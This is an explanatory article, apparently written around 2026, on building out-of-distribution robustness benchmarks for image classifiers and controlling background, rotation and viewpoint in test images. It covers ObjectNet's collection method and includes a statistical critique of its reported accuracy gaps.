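# Building out-of-distribution robustness benchmarks for vision models and controlling context in test images

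## What is an out-of-distribution test set, and what does it mean to control context in one?

An image classification model names the object in a picture by picking from a list of classes such as "teapot" or "coyote". Its developers evaluate it on a test set of labelled images that it did not train on. In an out-of-distribution test set, or shifted test set, the images differ from the training images in a known or suspected way. They might show teapots lying on their sides, or coyotes at a location where no training images were taken. Researchers build such sets to find out whether a model recognises the object or relies on whatever usually surrounds it.

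The most familiar ordinary test set comes from ImageNet, a database of labelled web photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became standard, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers queried image search engines for each class in several languages and paid online workers to confirm that each photograph showed it. Each image has one label. The organisers withheld the labels of the test images, so most researchers report results on the validation images, and "ImageNet's test set" usually means those.

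The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first answer is the correct label. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), it remains the most widely reported number in visual recognition. Top-1 accuracy is now high. On photographs that contain one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the paper reports 91.3% for EVA-02, one of the strongest models trained on ImageNet's own labels.

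Vision-language models train on images paired with text and can name objects without training on a fixed list of classes. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The model turns each class name into a vector w_c and the image into a vector f(x) of the same length, then predicts the class with the largest product w_c · f(x). The vision-language model SigLIP2-g scored 86.7% in the same comparison by Volkov and colleagues.

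### Distribution shift and the cow on the beach

ImageNet's validation photographs came from the same kinds of websites as its training photographs, by nearly the same procedure, so they are a reference test set, the ordinary set against which researchers compare a shifted one. Distribution shift is any change between the images a model trains on and the images it is later given, either in what they show or in how often they show it. The classes, such as "cow", stay the same.

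Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, illustrated the problem with three photographs of cows and a commercial recognition service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", none of which named an animal. For another seaside picture, the closest label was "mammal". Three pictures cannot show how common such failures are, but they illustrate what people mean by context, which is everything in an image other than the labelled object, chiefly the background and the other objects.

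Some shifts are synthetic, meaning that a program applies them to existing images. ImageNet-C, for instance, adds noise, blur and simulated weather to ImageNet's photographs. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, contrasts these with natural shifts, such as changes in scene composition or lighting, and notes that natural shifts are much harder to define. We can state exactly how much blur a program added, but it is less clear how much a beach differs from a meadow, or what else changes between photographs of a cow in each place.

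### Why web photographs tie objects to their usual places

The photographs in these collections are ones that people wanted to share. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues argue in *ObjectNet* that this excludes many backgrounds, rotations and lighting conditions before anyone builds a dataset. Few people photograph a chair lying on its side in a bathroom, let alone share the picture. Keyword search narrows the selection further. In 2011, Torralba and Efros pointed out in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that the mugs returned by a web image search for "mug" almost always had right-facing handles, and that the boats in a standard dataset were all on water.

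A classifier can use such regularities. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) defines contextual information bias as the case where elements other than the target object appear more often with one class than with others, and so help to identify it. Ordinary training does not discourage this. If boats always appear with water, then water is good evidence for a boat, and relying on it raises the score on a reference test set with the same regularity. ImageNet's organisers saw this problem early and, as Russakovsky and colleagues explain, added a task in which the model must also draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the object's appearance rather than its surroundings. The box helps only in part, since a model can locate a cow correctly and still use the grass to classify it.

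Torralba and Efros measured how distinctive the datasets of their day were by training a simple classifier to tell which of 12 datasets an image came from, using 1,000 training images from each. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Even when the images were cropped to the cars in them, the classifier identified the source among five datasets 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The cars themselves differed between datasets, with more side views in one and more racing cars in another.

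Larger datasets still have this problem. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three web-scale collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) and a modern network, which named the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that much of this accuracy comes from image resolution rather than what the pictures show. The collections hold images of different typical sizes, and shrinking them to a common size leaves faint traces. When they gave one such classifier 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 pixels square, it assigned 808 of them to DataComp, where small images are common. Grouping the photographs by content, without using dataset labels, matched the true sources only 46.95% of the time.

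That correction is important but may go too far. A simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 66.9%, so the features contain some information about the source even though they do not form natural groups by source. But a classifier's ability to identify a photograph's dataset is weak evidence that a model trained on one dataset will fail on another.

Torralba and Efros tested the failure directly by training a "car" classifier on each of six datasets and running it on all six. Average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks true cars above everything else, was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they did not. The loss ranged from 7% of the original score for the classifier trained on PASCAL to 73% for the one trained on Caltech-101. For "person", classifiers trained on PASCAL or ImageNet did better on the other datasets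 than on their own, presumably because some of the others were easier. Cross-dataset tests can therefore show that datasets differ, but they can't separate the effects of context, camera angle, image difficulty and disagreement over what counts as a car.

### Recognition in unfamiliar places

Camera traps come closer to isolating the background. They are fixed cameras in the wild, triggered by heat or motion, so no photographer chooses the shot and the scenery barely changes between pictures from the same camera. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken at those locations on different days and at nine new locations. With empty frames removed, the error rate was 19.06% at the training locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in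 both test sets, so rarer animals are unlikely to explain the difference.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) gives the common explanation that models do worse at new camera locations because a fixed camera photographs the same scene repeatedly and models learn to exploit it. But when Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animals, error still rose from 8.14% at familiar locations to 19.56% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap in percentage points but increased it in relative terms. The crops kept a little scenery around the animal, and the locations also differed in flash type, lighting and camera position. Background probably accounts for a good part of the gap, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

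The pattern also appears in other collections. Fergus cites an experiment on Canadian park images in which the strongest of six networks named 95.6% of animals correctly at places it had trained on, but only 68.7% at new places. Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model for biology, at 546 camera traps, giving it the list of species to expect at each. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 traps and lay between 50% and 80% at 162 others. This spread shows that an average over many places is a poor guide to accuracy at any one of them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the traps differ in their animals as well as their scenery.

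Images from even a single site change over time. On 20 of those traps, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a site's past images and tested it on the following period. Plain fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%. They attribute the loss partly to having few and uneven examples, and partly to changes in species and backgrounds between periods.

### Control as a change of weights

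A little notation makes clear what a controlled test set does. Write y for the class and c for the context, and let a(y, c) be a model's accuracy on images of class y in context c. Each such combination is a cell; "cow, on a beach" is one. On an ordinary test set, accuracy for class y is

accuracy(y) = Σ_c p(c | y) · a(y, c)

where p(c | y) is the share of class y's images that show context c. Cells that people photograph often count for a lot, and rare ones hardly count. A controlled set replaces these weights with a distribution q(c) that is the same for every class:

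controlled accuracy(y) = Σ_c q(c) · a(y, c)

Averaging over the classes gives the overall score in both cases.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of cows on grass and 50% of cows on beaches. On an ordinary test set where 90% of the cows stand on grass and the rest on beaches, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5%. On a controlled set with half in each place, the same model scores 72.5%. The 18-point drop is the change in the share of cows on grass multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the two places, (0.9 − 0.5) × (95 − 50). A model that did equally well in both places would show no drop. If it were right on 90.5% of cows everywhere, it would tie with the first model on the ordinary set and beat it by 18 points on the controlled one.

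The weights must be the same for every class because a model could otherwise use context to predict the class. Borji uses the example of a model that learns cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of each animal, with 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels on grass and the rest on sand. A program that looked only at the ground, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, would be right 90% of the time. If both animals had the same mixture of grass and sand, its accuracy would fall to 50%, because the ground would no longer help predict the class.

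A factor is any one property that can vary between images. To control a factor is to make it independent of the class in this way or to hold it fixed. COIL-100, an early collection that Torralba and Efros mention, held the background fixed by showing a hundred household objects against black. This removes the background as a clue to the class, but results on these images don't show how well a model recognizes objects in real rooms.

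Shift and control are separate properties. A test set with every cow on sand and every camel on grass is strongly shifted but not controlled, because the ground still predicts the animal, only in reverse. A controlled set may contain many ordinary pictures. A controlled score depends on the choice of q, so it is not the model's "true" accuracy. With one cow in ten on grass, for example, the model above would score 54.5%. Reporting the accuracy in each cell, or the lowest of these (worst-group accuracy, here 50%), is often more informative. Effective robustness instead measures how far a shifted score exceeds the score predicted from the reference score.

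The example also assumes that a(y, c) stays constant when the weights change. But a(y, c) is an average over distance, light, breed and everything else that varies within a cell, so it can differ between two real collections of photographs. If the beach cows in a new test set happen to be smaller in the frame than those in the old one, accuracy will fall because of the cows' size rather than the beach.

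### Four grades of control

Builders of test sets have four broad ways of handling context, which give progressively firmer grounds for blaming it when accuracy falls.

The weakest way to control context is to record it afterwards. Annotators or another model label the setting of each object in an existing test set, and the analyst computes accuracy for each combination of class and context. This takes little work and allows the reweighting above, but rare combinations stay rare, and those with no images give no estimate. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. If 90% of a class stood on grass, only five images would remain for all other contexts, and an accuracy of 50% measured on five images has a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

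Recording the context also doesn't remove other differences that are correlated with it. For example, beach photographs may come from holidaymakers standing far away in harsh light. Volkov and colleagues marked which ImageNet objects appear only as reflections, in a mirror or in water, and SigLIP2-g scored 93.4% on those images against 89.7% on single-label images in general. Reflection itself is unlikely to make objects easier to recognise. With 228 such images, the difference could be partly chance, and photographs with reflections probably also show easier classes or cleaner scenes.

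With selected context, the builder searches existing photographs until there are enough examples of each rare combination of class and context. This can also make the proportions of contexts equal across classes. However, other features that accompany a context remain, such as holidaymakers and harsh light on a beach, and the selection rule adds its own bias. A search for "cow on beach" favours pictures in which both are obvious. A builder who keeps the images that an existing model gets wrong gets a set that is unfairly hard for that model and similar ones, a danger that Torralba and Efros noted for hard examples mined by algorithm. Splitting camera-trap images by location is also a form of selection. It eliminates the photographer's choice, but the locations also differ in vegetation, camera and animals.

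Assigned context means that the builder chooses the setting at random before the picture is taken. The builder might draw "chair, on its side, in a kitchen", and someone then stages and photographs that scene. Unlike selecting existing images, randomisation balances, on average, even the factors that nobody thought to record, such as the age of the chair or the quality of the phone. It cannot balance what happens after the draw. A bathroom has bathroom lighting, and a person may stand closer in a small room. People also follow some instructions better than others. Barbu and colleagues, who assigned background, rotation and viewpoint in this way for ObjectNet, list several correlations that remained: people hold some objects in the hand more than others, certain classes tend to have particular colours, and some objects are awkward to rotate. Each combination of conditions also contains different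 individual objects, so comparisons need enough images for those differences to average out.

The strictest level of control is swapped context, where the same object appears in two images and only its surroundings change. The benchmark builder can cut a cow out of a meadow photo and paste it onto a beach (a composite), produce both images from 3D models (rendered images), or have a generative model repaint the background (a generated image). If a vision model recognises the cow on grass but misses it on sand, the cow's breed and pose can't be the reason, because they are the same in both images.

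Editing a test image to change its context can leave artifacts that the benchmark doesn't control. A pasted cow may have a hard outline, no shadow and sunlight from the wrong side, and a generative model may alter the cow while repainting the ground. Even flawless editing involves a trade-off. A real beach reflects light onto a cow's belly, so leaving every pixel of the cow unchanged produces an image no camera would have taken, but correcting the light changes the cow's appearance along with its context. Tighter control therefore tends to make images less realistic, and it doesn't guarantee that the result carries over to ordinary photographs.

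### Rotation, viewpoint, background and neighbours

Object rotation and camera viewpoint are easy to confuse because both can reveal the same part of an object. Object rotation is how the object sits in its surroundings, such as whether a mug stands upright or lies on its side. Camera viewpoint is where the picture is taken from, such as above the object or level with it. A photo taken from above an upright mug shows the open rim, and so does one taken at table height facing the mouth of a fallen mug.

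Rotating an object and moving the camera can give the object the same shape in the picture but different surroundings. Let R be the object's orientation in the room and V the camera's. Distance aside, the object's shape in the picture depends only on V⁻¹R, its orientation relative to the camera, whereas the appearance of the room depends on V. The upright mug seen from above has a tabletop behind it, while the fallen mug has a wall behind it and shadows in different places. On a blank backdrop with even light, the two pictures would be practically the same. A test set that varies only rotation therefore tests unusual poses in a normally oriented scene, while one that varies viewpoint changes the view of object and scene together. To separate the effects, a builder has to vary rotation and viewpoint independently.

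Background and neighbouring objects both count as context, but they can mislead a model in different ways. Background, such as the grass behind a cow, is usually just a clue to the label, while a neighbouring object can also be a rival answer. Volkov and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph labelled "computer mouse" that also contains a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, all of them ImageNet classes. The keyboard makes "mouse" a better guess, but a model that answers "desk" is marked wrong even though there is a desk in the picture. They found objects from more than one class in 33.3% of the validation images. Borji raises the same concern about ObjectNet, whose photographs are more cluttered than ImageNet's, so some of the accuracy that models lose there may come from the number of objects in view and not from the choice of room. Scenery can occasionally be a rival answer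 too, since ImageNet's classes include "cliff".

Cropping gives a rough idea of how much an object's surroundings contribute to a model's score. Volkov and colleagues tested models on tight crops of every object they had annotated. EVA-02 fell from 91.4% on whole images to 58.0% on the crops, and SigLIP2-g fell from 89.0% to 71.4%. They then enlarged each crop until it was about to touch another annotated object, which restored some background without including other annotated objects. EVA-02 scored 77.8% on these larger crops, and SigLIP2-g scored 78.9%.

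The 33-point fall for EVA-02 reflects more than the loss of context. Many of the tight crops show small objects that no one would have asked about in the full picture, and Volkov and colleagues suggest that models trained on whole images cope badly with small, tight crops. The enlarged crops also leave out objects whose boxes overlapped others, so the two sets contain different objects. A fairer comparison uses only the largest object in each image. In that comparison, EVA-02 lost 10.8 points and SigLIP2-g lost 6.8. Part of that loss comes from stricter marking, because a whole image counts as correct if the model names any of the objects in it.

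## How are photographs with assigned backgrounds and viewpoints collected?

Cropping and reweighting use existing photographs. The alternative is to stage new test photographs by having someone place an object according to instructions and photograph it. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet this way. They hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to pose household objects in their own homes, and randomly assigned the room, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. MIT News reported in *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models* (2019) that it took three years to conceive the dataset and design its app, and another year to gather the photographs.

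### Posing a chair without showing a picture of one

Each job began with a list of ten object classes. The worker picked one they had at home or asked for ten others. The app offered rarer classes more often so that things nearly everyone owns would not dominate the dataset. The finished dataset has about 160 photographs per class, with a standard deviation of 44.

The worker then switched to their phone, where the app described the object in one to four words. The app didn't show an example, because a picture of a red enamel teapot would have led people to look for a similar one, and Barbu and colleagues wanted whatever teapots people had. The only exceptions were forks and spoons, for which the app showed a rough sketch because people disagreed so much about which side of a fork is which.

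The app explained each pose without a picture by drawing a rectangular box with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. The box started in an ordinary position, with the chair upright and facing the worker, then turned to the assigned one. Objects that look the same all the way round had one labelled axis, and spherical ones had none. A second animation showed where to photograph the object from. The worker carried the object to the assigned room, posed it, and lined it up with the box, which the app now drew over the phone's live camera view. This overlay was essential because people could not reliably remember a rotation while arranging the object.

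Some details came from trial and error. A cube confused workers when the object was long or flat, so each class got a box with roughly its own proportions. In about a third of the jobs, the app also showed a 3D car in the desired rotation as a cue. Cars are not in the dataset, so this didn't suggest what the object should look like. The labelled faces introduced a slight bias, since a worker can't follow "front of the chair" with a stool-like chair that has no front.

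ObjectNet used four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom), three viewpoints (from above, from the side and at 45 degrees) and 50 rotations, which makes 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 combinations for each class. With 160 photographs per class, at least 70% of the combinations must be empty, so nobody can use ObjectNet to measure how well a model recognises chairs lying on their left side in a kitchen from above. Random assignment still gives the kitchen photographs of a class roughly the same mixture of rotations and viewpoints as the bedroom ones, so an analyst can compare rooms using about 40 photographs per class in each. Each viewpoint has about 53 photographs per class, but each rotation has only about three, which is too few to say much about any one class.

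The rotations are also the least exact of the three factors. Workers could pose an object to within about 20 degrees of the target, depending on the axis. Barbu and colleagues write that they could have reduced this error, but accepted it to avoid showing example objects. Fifty directions spread evenly over a sphere lie roughly 30 degrees apart, so an error of 20 degrees can leave an object closer to a neighbouring rotation than to the one the app requested. The dataset records the requested rotation, which only roughly indicates the pose in the photograph.

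### Throwing away half the photographs

Workers first confirmed on their phones that each of their photographs showed the right kind of object and was not too blurry. The researchers then had people inspect every image, and kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers.

The most common fault, found in 23% of all the images, was a photograph of a screen. Many workers who didn't have an object had photographed a picture of one instead. Barbu and colleagues removed these images because models recognise them very easily. Their backgrounds also weren't controlled, since the pictures came from the web. Another 20% of images came from centralised workplaces that employ many Mechanical Turk workers, where the same few rooms would have appeared behind many people's objects. About 10% showed the wrong room or, much more rarely, a face or other private information. These groups overlap,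 so their percentages add up to more than the 48% of images that the researchers discarded. According to MIT News, some workers had also tried to help by adding labels to their objects or setting them against white backgrounds.

Discarding photographs after a random draw can undo some of the balance that the draw created. If people fail more often with an upside-down chair in a bathroom than with an upright mug in a kitchen, the accepted photographs will include too few of the harder combinations, and some classes will again appear more often in some contexts. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that rejection can skew the distribution, but they also report that workers tended to get either nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. This suggests that most rejections depended much more on the worker than on what the app had asked for, which would limit the skew. The skew is a greater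 concern for rare objects, because photographs meant to show them were more likely to show the wrong thing.

The inspectors were told to reject a photograph only for a clear violation. If they had rejected every photograph whose object they found hard to make out, only images that are easy for people would have remained, and a comparison between people and models would have favoured people.

### What the instructions left open

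The app specified a room but not where in the room to put the object or how much clutter to include. A "bedroom" photograph might show a hairbrush on a bare sheet or on a crowded dressing table. The app also included no instructions for keeping an object in an awkward pose, so some workers propped it up and others held it. Workers matched the rotation of soft objects such as T-shirts but folded them as they liked.

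Clutter and folds mostly make objects harder to recognise. Visible hands, typical colours and limits on how some objects can be rotated can also reveal the class, so ObjectNet controls the room much better than it controls context as a whole.

The objects also differ from those in ImageNet. Many of the workers lived outside the United States, and MIT News mentions ripe oranges that are green and bananas of unfamiliar sizes. A model that fails on a green orange in a bathroom may be failing because of the orange's color rather than the room. Random assignment keeps these differences from biasing comparisons within ObjectNet, since green oranges are about equally likely to appear in every room. However, the differences can still affect the comparison between ObjectNet and ImageNet, which produced the main reported drop in accuracy.

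ObjectNet's objects are mostly in full view. In *Growing ObjectNet*, Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) were designing a procedure for the next version that would also control occlusion, where something in front of an object hides part of it. The procedure would control how much of the object is hidden and which of its important parts are hidden. Few earlier datasets had focused on partly hidden objects, and almost all of those used artificial occlusion. In the team's preliminary experiments, models adapted fairly easily to artificial occlusion but not to real occlusion, probably because the outline of a real obstruction is harder to find.

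Other extensions reuse the existing photographs. For Spoken ObjectNet, Mechanical Turk workers described the images aloud, since people say more than they are willing to type. Models then had to match images to descriptions. Mayo and colleagues report that performance dropped even more on this task than on naming objects. They were also turning the descriptions into tests of captioning and question answering.

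The same team checked whether the staging had produced bad photographs. They collected about 140,000 judgements from people who saw a cropped image for a short, varying time and then chose among 50 classes. The viewing times people needed were distributed similarly for ObjectNet and ImageNet. This is decent evidence that odd poses and viewpoints do not make the objects unrecognisable, but weaker evidence about backgrounds, because cropping removes much of the room.

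### Common-O Bench: four photographers and 129 objects

A small team can avoid most rejected photographs by taking the pictures itself. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) introduced Common-O Bench, a test in which a model sees two pictures and has to say which objects appear in both. Four machine learning researchers at Meta took all the real photographs with their phones. The other images, slightly more than half of the total, came from a video game engine. This benchmark and a harder, wholly synthetic companion together contain 129 different objects.

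The photographer chose up to seven objects and a background, such as a blanket, a counter or the floor. They added the objects one at a time and photographed the scene after each addition, using several angles along the way. Then they moved to a new background and added the objects in a different order and orientation. Objects could overlap slightly as long as a person could still easily recognise all of them.

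Four people used backgrounds they found convenient rather than drawing them at random, which Ross and colleagues list as a limitation. One advantage over ObjectNet's procedure is that the same physical mug appears on both the blanket and the counter, so the background can change while the object stays the same. This is close to swapped context, without any image editing. However, the paper doesn't report accuracy by background, and its main comparison isn't about background.

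When asked whether a particular object was in a single image, the 13 models were right 65% to 85% of the time. On pairs of images, the two best models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, reached 35%. Ross and colleagues conclude that the models can perceive objects but struggle to reason across scenes.

The single-image and pair scores are not on the same scale, however. The single-image questions are yes-or-no, so guessing gives about 50% if the two answers are equally common. For pairs, a model must pick out exactly the right objects from a list, and the paper's sample questions list seven. If a model judges each object correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right with probability p⁷. For p = 0.8 that is 21%, even if the reasoning adds no difficulty. Llama 4 Scout scored 80.3% on single images and 35.1% on pairs, so its low score on pairs needs no special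 explanation. PerceptionLM 8B had the best single-image score, 84.6%, for which the same formula gives 31% on pairs, but it scored only 1.9%. It had no training on multiple images, and the researchers had to join the two pictures into one before showing them to it.

### Turntables and blacked-out rooms

Machines can pose an object much more exactly than a person following an animation can. *What can we learn about CNNs* (2015) describes iLab-20M, a dataset of more than 20 million photographs of toy vehicles on a motorised turntable. The turntable stopped at eight angles under an arch of 11 cameras. Four lamps shone one at a time or all together, giving five lighting conditions, and each camera used three focus settings. The cameras photographed every combination, producing 8 × 11 × 5 × 3 = 1,320 photographs of each toy on each background. *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose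 Information* (2016) reports 704 toys in 15 categories, each on at least 14 backgrounds.

The backgrounds are satellite images printed at the scale of the toys. Leksut writes in *iLab-2M*, which describes iLab-20M and a smaller selection from it, that each toy came with backgrounds that suited it, with cars on roads, boats on water and trains on rails. The background can therefore reveal what the toy is, so iLab-20M controls nearly everything except context. Its poses are also limited, because a turntable rotates a car but never turns it upside down.

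*CORe50* (2017) describes a dataset of 50 household objects in ten categories, including cups, scissors and remote controls. Someone held each object at arm's length in 11 sessions, eight indoors and three outdoors, for about 300 frames each time. Every object appears in every setting, so every class has the same mixture of backgrounds. But lighting and scenery both changed between sessions, so their effects are hard to separate. Each category also has only about five objects, and 300 frames of one cup in one garden contain far less information than photographs of 300 different cups would.

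Researchers can also hold context fixed in a laboratory to study other factors. For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed objects in their usual poses on grey cloth in a blacked-out room, varying the camera settings and the brightness of two lamps. They arranged 100 scenes from ten classes, each with two to five objects of the same kind, and kept 37,558 photographs. A computer operated the camera, but one pass through the settings still took 40 to 60 minutes, which comes to between 130 and 200 hours for 100 scenes at two light levels.

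Only two of the 23 image classifiers did about as well on these plain scenes as on ImageNet. The others lost between 10% and 50%. On well-exposed photographs, however, eight of the ten best models matched or beat their ImageNet scores, so images that were too dark or too bright accounted for much of the loss. ObjectNet's workers photographed objects in their homes with their own phones, in whatever light they had. If bathrooms are dimmer than kitchens, a difference in accuracy between the two rooms may be partly due to exposure.

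SNAP also shows that the age of objects can affect a result. Most of ImageNet's photographs date from before 2009, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that the only models to correctly classify modern mobile phones were vision-language models that had not been further trained on ImageNet. Any newly staged test set will contain some newer products, and a model may misclassify them even in an ordinary setting.

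A cheaper way to vary the camera is to rephotograph existing pictures, as was done for ImageNet-ES. Kotseruba and Tsotsos explain that the dataset was made by displaying 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a television and photographing the screen with 64 combinations of camera settings, with and without other light in the room. Photographs of screens ruined nearly a quarter of ObjectNet's submissions, but they work here because the aim is to vary the camera and the light, and each picture can keep its original background.

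### Staged photographs in 2026

Most new staged datasets in 2026 come from robotics and other applied fields. Unlike ObjectNet, none of the four described here assigns backgrounds at random, but some control another factor more tightly.

*RoboLight* (2026) presents 2,800 recordings of a real robot handling objects, in which only the lighting varies. The robot's movements are synchronised across lighting conditions, so the same moment of a task is recorded under different lights. A person repositioning objects by hand could not match this precision. The recordings are meant for training and testing robots, but the method would work equally well for a recognition test.

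*VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure* (2026) describes 151 tabletop scenes that vary in the number (one to five), identity and arrangement of their objects. To get exact labels, the researchers used additional images in which a printed marker identified each object, but they showed the models only the images without markers. This solves a problem with ObjectNet, which records where an object should have been rather than where it was.

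*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of difficulty with less control. Of its 7,183 examples, 1,660 are additional real photographs, some from the internet and some the researchers' own. Annotators decided afterwards whether each picture was difficult because of its materials, viewpoint, lighting or geometry (which includes clutter). Wu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these factors remain entangled in real scenes, so a low score on pictures labelled "lighting" may be partly due to shiny surfaces.

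Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, photographed discarded items in Bangladesh, such as mango peel and syringes. Their dataset has 4,160 images of 172 items in 23 classes. They often moved an item to another surface between shots, and 63 items appear on more than one background. They recorded the backgrounds afterwards instead of assigning them.

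Jahan and colleagues did carefully track which photographs show the same item. When they divided the images at random, 155 of the 172 items appeared in both the training and the test set, so a model could succeed by remembering a particular bottle. This overlap raised the accuracy of two models not pretrained on ImageNet by 15 to 19 points compared with a test on unseen items. ObjectNet avoids the problem by having no training set. Anyone who splits a turntable set or *CORe50* into training and test images has to put all photographs of an object in the same set. Repeated photographs also make test results look more precise than they are, so Jahan and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling the 172 items rather than the 4,160 images.

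## How much of the accuracy lost on ObjectNet is due to background, rotation and viewpoint?

In 2019 Barbu and colleagues tested ObjectNet on six strong image classifiers from successive years: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-v4, NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L. All six had been trained on ImageNet, so the comparison used only the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes that ImageNet also has. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's images of those classes. ResNet-152 correctly identified 29% of the ObjectNet objects. The newer models did better on both datasets, but the gap between the two showed no sign of narrowing.

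Later models have recovered much of this loss, so the original scores are out of date, but the explanation given for them still matters. Barbu and colleagues attributed the drop to the three factors they had randomised: background, rotation and viewpoint. These factors probably contribute, but the published figures overstate their effect, and the evidence is weakest for background.

### The gap between the best and worst conditions

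Barbu and colleagues broke down ResNet-152's accuracy by room, rotation and viewpoint. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations, and 15 between the best and worst viewpoints. They report that accuracy mostly returned to its ImageNet level when they kept only the better conditions.

Even at face value, these gaps explain less of the lost accuracy than they seem to. Because ObjectNet assigns conditions at random, a model loses only the difference between its accuracy in the conditions that ImageNet favours and its accuracy in the average condition. If accuracy is spread evenly between best and worst, that difference is half the gap, which gives 7.5 + 10 + 7.5 = 25 points for the three factors together. This estimate assumes that ImageNet always shows objects in their best condition, which is generous, and that the three losses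 add up. It still leaves 15 to 20 points unexplained. Combinations of factors, such as an upside-down teapot seen from above, could reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, but the breakdown takes one factor at a time and can't show this.

A more serious problem is how Barbu and colleagues calculated the gaps. The easiest room might be the kitchen for mugs and the bedroom for pillows, in which case comparing all kitchen photographs with all bedroom photographs would hide a real effect. They therefore ranked the conditions separately for each class, from highest accuracy to lowest, and then averaged across classes by rank. But they used the same photographs for the ranking and the averaging. Even if the room made no difference, one room would rank highest for each class by chance and another lowest, so averaging by rank would still produce a gap. Adding more classes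 doesn't remove this gap, because chance separates the top and bottom ranks in the same direction for every class.

The following calculation is a rough check and does not appear in any of the published analyses. Each class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If the true accuracy is 29% in every room, the measured accuracy in one room has a standard error of

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 40) ≈ 0.072,

or 7.2 points. The highest and lowest of four such measurements differ by 2.06 standard errors on average, assuming that the errors are roughly normal. The expected gap is therefore 2.06 × 7.2, or about 15 points. That is the gap Barbu and colleagues reported, and here it comes from chance alone.

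The same calculation gives different answers for the other two factors:

| Factor | Conditions | Photographs per class in each | Reported gap (points) | Gap expected from chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4 | 40 | 15 | about 15 |
| Viewpoint | 3 | 53 | 15 | about 10.5 |
| Rotation | 50 | 3 | 20 | about 90 |

With only three photographs per rotation, a model would almost certainly miss all three for some rotation and would usually get all three right for another. This would produce a gap much larger than the reported 20 points, so Barbu and colleagues must have grouped or weighted the rotations in a way they don't describe. They caution that some classes lack photographs for some rotations. We can't tell how much of the 20-point gap is due to chance.

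For background and viewpoint, the calculation slightly overstates how much accuracy varies by chance, because accuracy is not 29% for every class. ResNet-152 recognised 60% to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates. Measured accuracy varies less by chance when the true value is close to 0% or 100%. If the standard deviation of accuracy across classes is 20 points, which is a guess, the standard error for a room falls to about 6.4 points and the gap expected by chance falls to about 13 points.

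Independent sources of variation add as squares, so subtracting 13 from 15 would underestimate the real effect of the room. A gap of 15 points among four rooms corresponds to a standard deviation of 15 / 2.06 ≈ 7.3. The part due to real differences is √(7.3² − 6.4²) ≈ 3.5 points, which corresponds to a true gap of about 7 points between the best and worst rooms. This estimate is fragile, because it would fall to about 5 points if the reported gap had been 14 instead of 15. The same steps give about 12 points for viewpoint, where the evidence for a real effect is noticeably stronger.

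An analyst could estimate the effects of room, rotation and viewpoint without taking new photographs, since ObjectNet records the ones requested for every image. The analyst would rank the conditions by accuracy on half of each class's photographs, then measure the gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked conditions on the other half. Chance differences in one half don't carry over to the other, so a factor with no effect would show an average gap of zero. With only 20 photographs per room, the ranking would often be wrong, so the method would understate a real gap.

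Chance also affects the claim that choosing the better conditions restores most of the lost accuracy. There are 12 combinations of room and viewpoint, with about 13 photographs per class in each. Even if neither factor mattered, picking the highest-scoring combination for each class would raise average accuracy from 29% to nearly 50% by luck. Barbu and colleagues don't say exactly which conditions they kept or how high the accuracy rose, so this shows only that such a selection can produce a large recovery by chance alone.

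### Training on a few ObjectNet images

The other argument for the controls comes from fine-tuning (further training). ObjectNet's terms forbid training on it, but Barbu and colleagues made one exception to test why it was hard. If the difficulty came from a superficial quality of the photographs, such as the look of phone pictures taken in homes, a few examples should let a model adjust.

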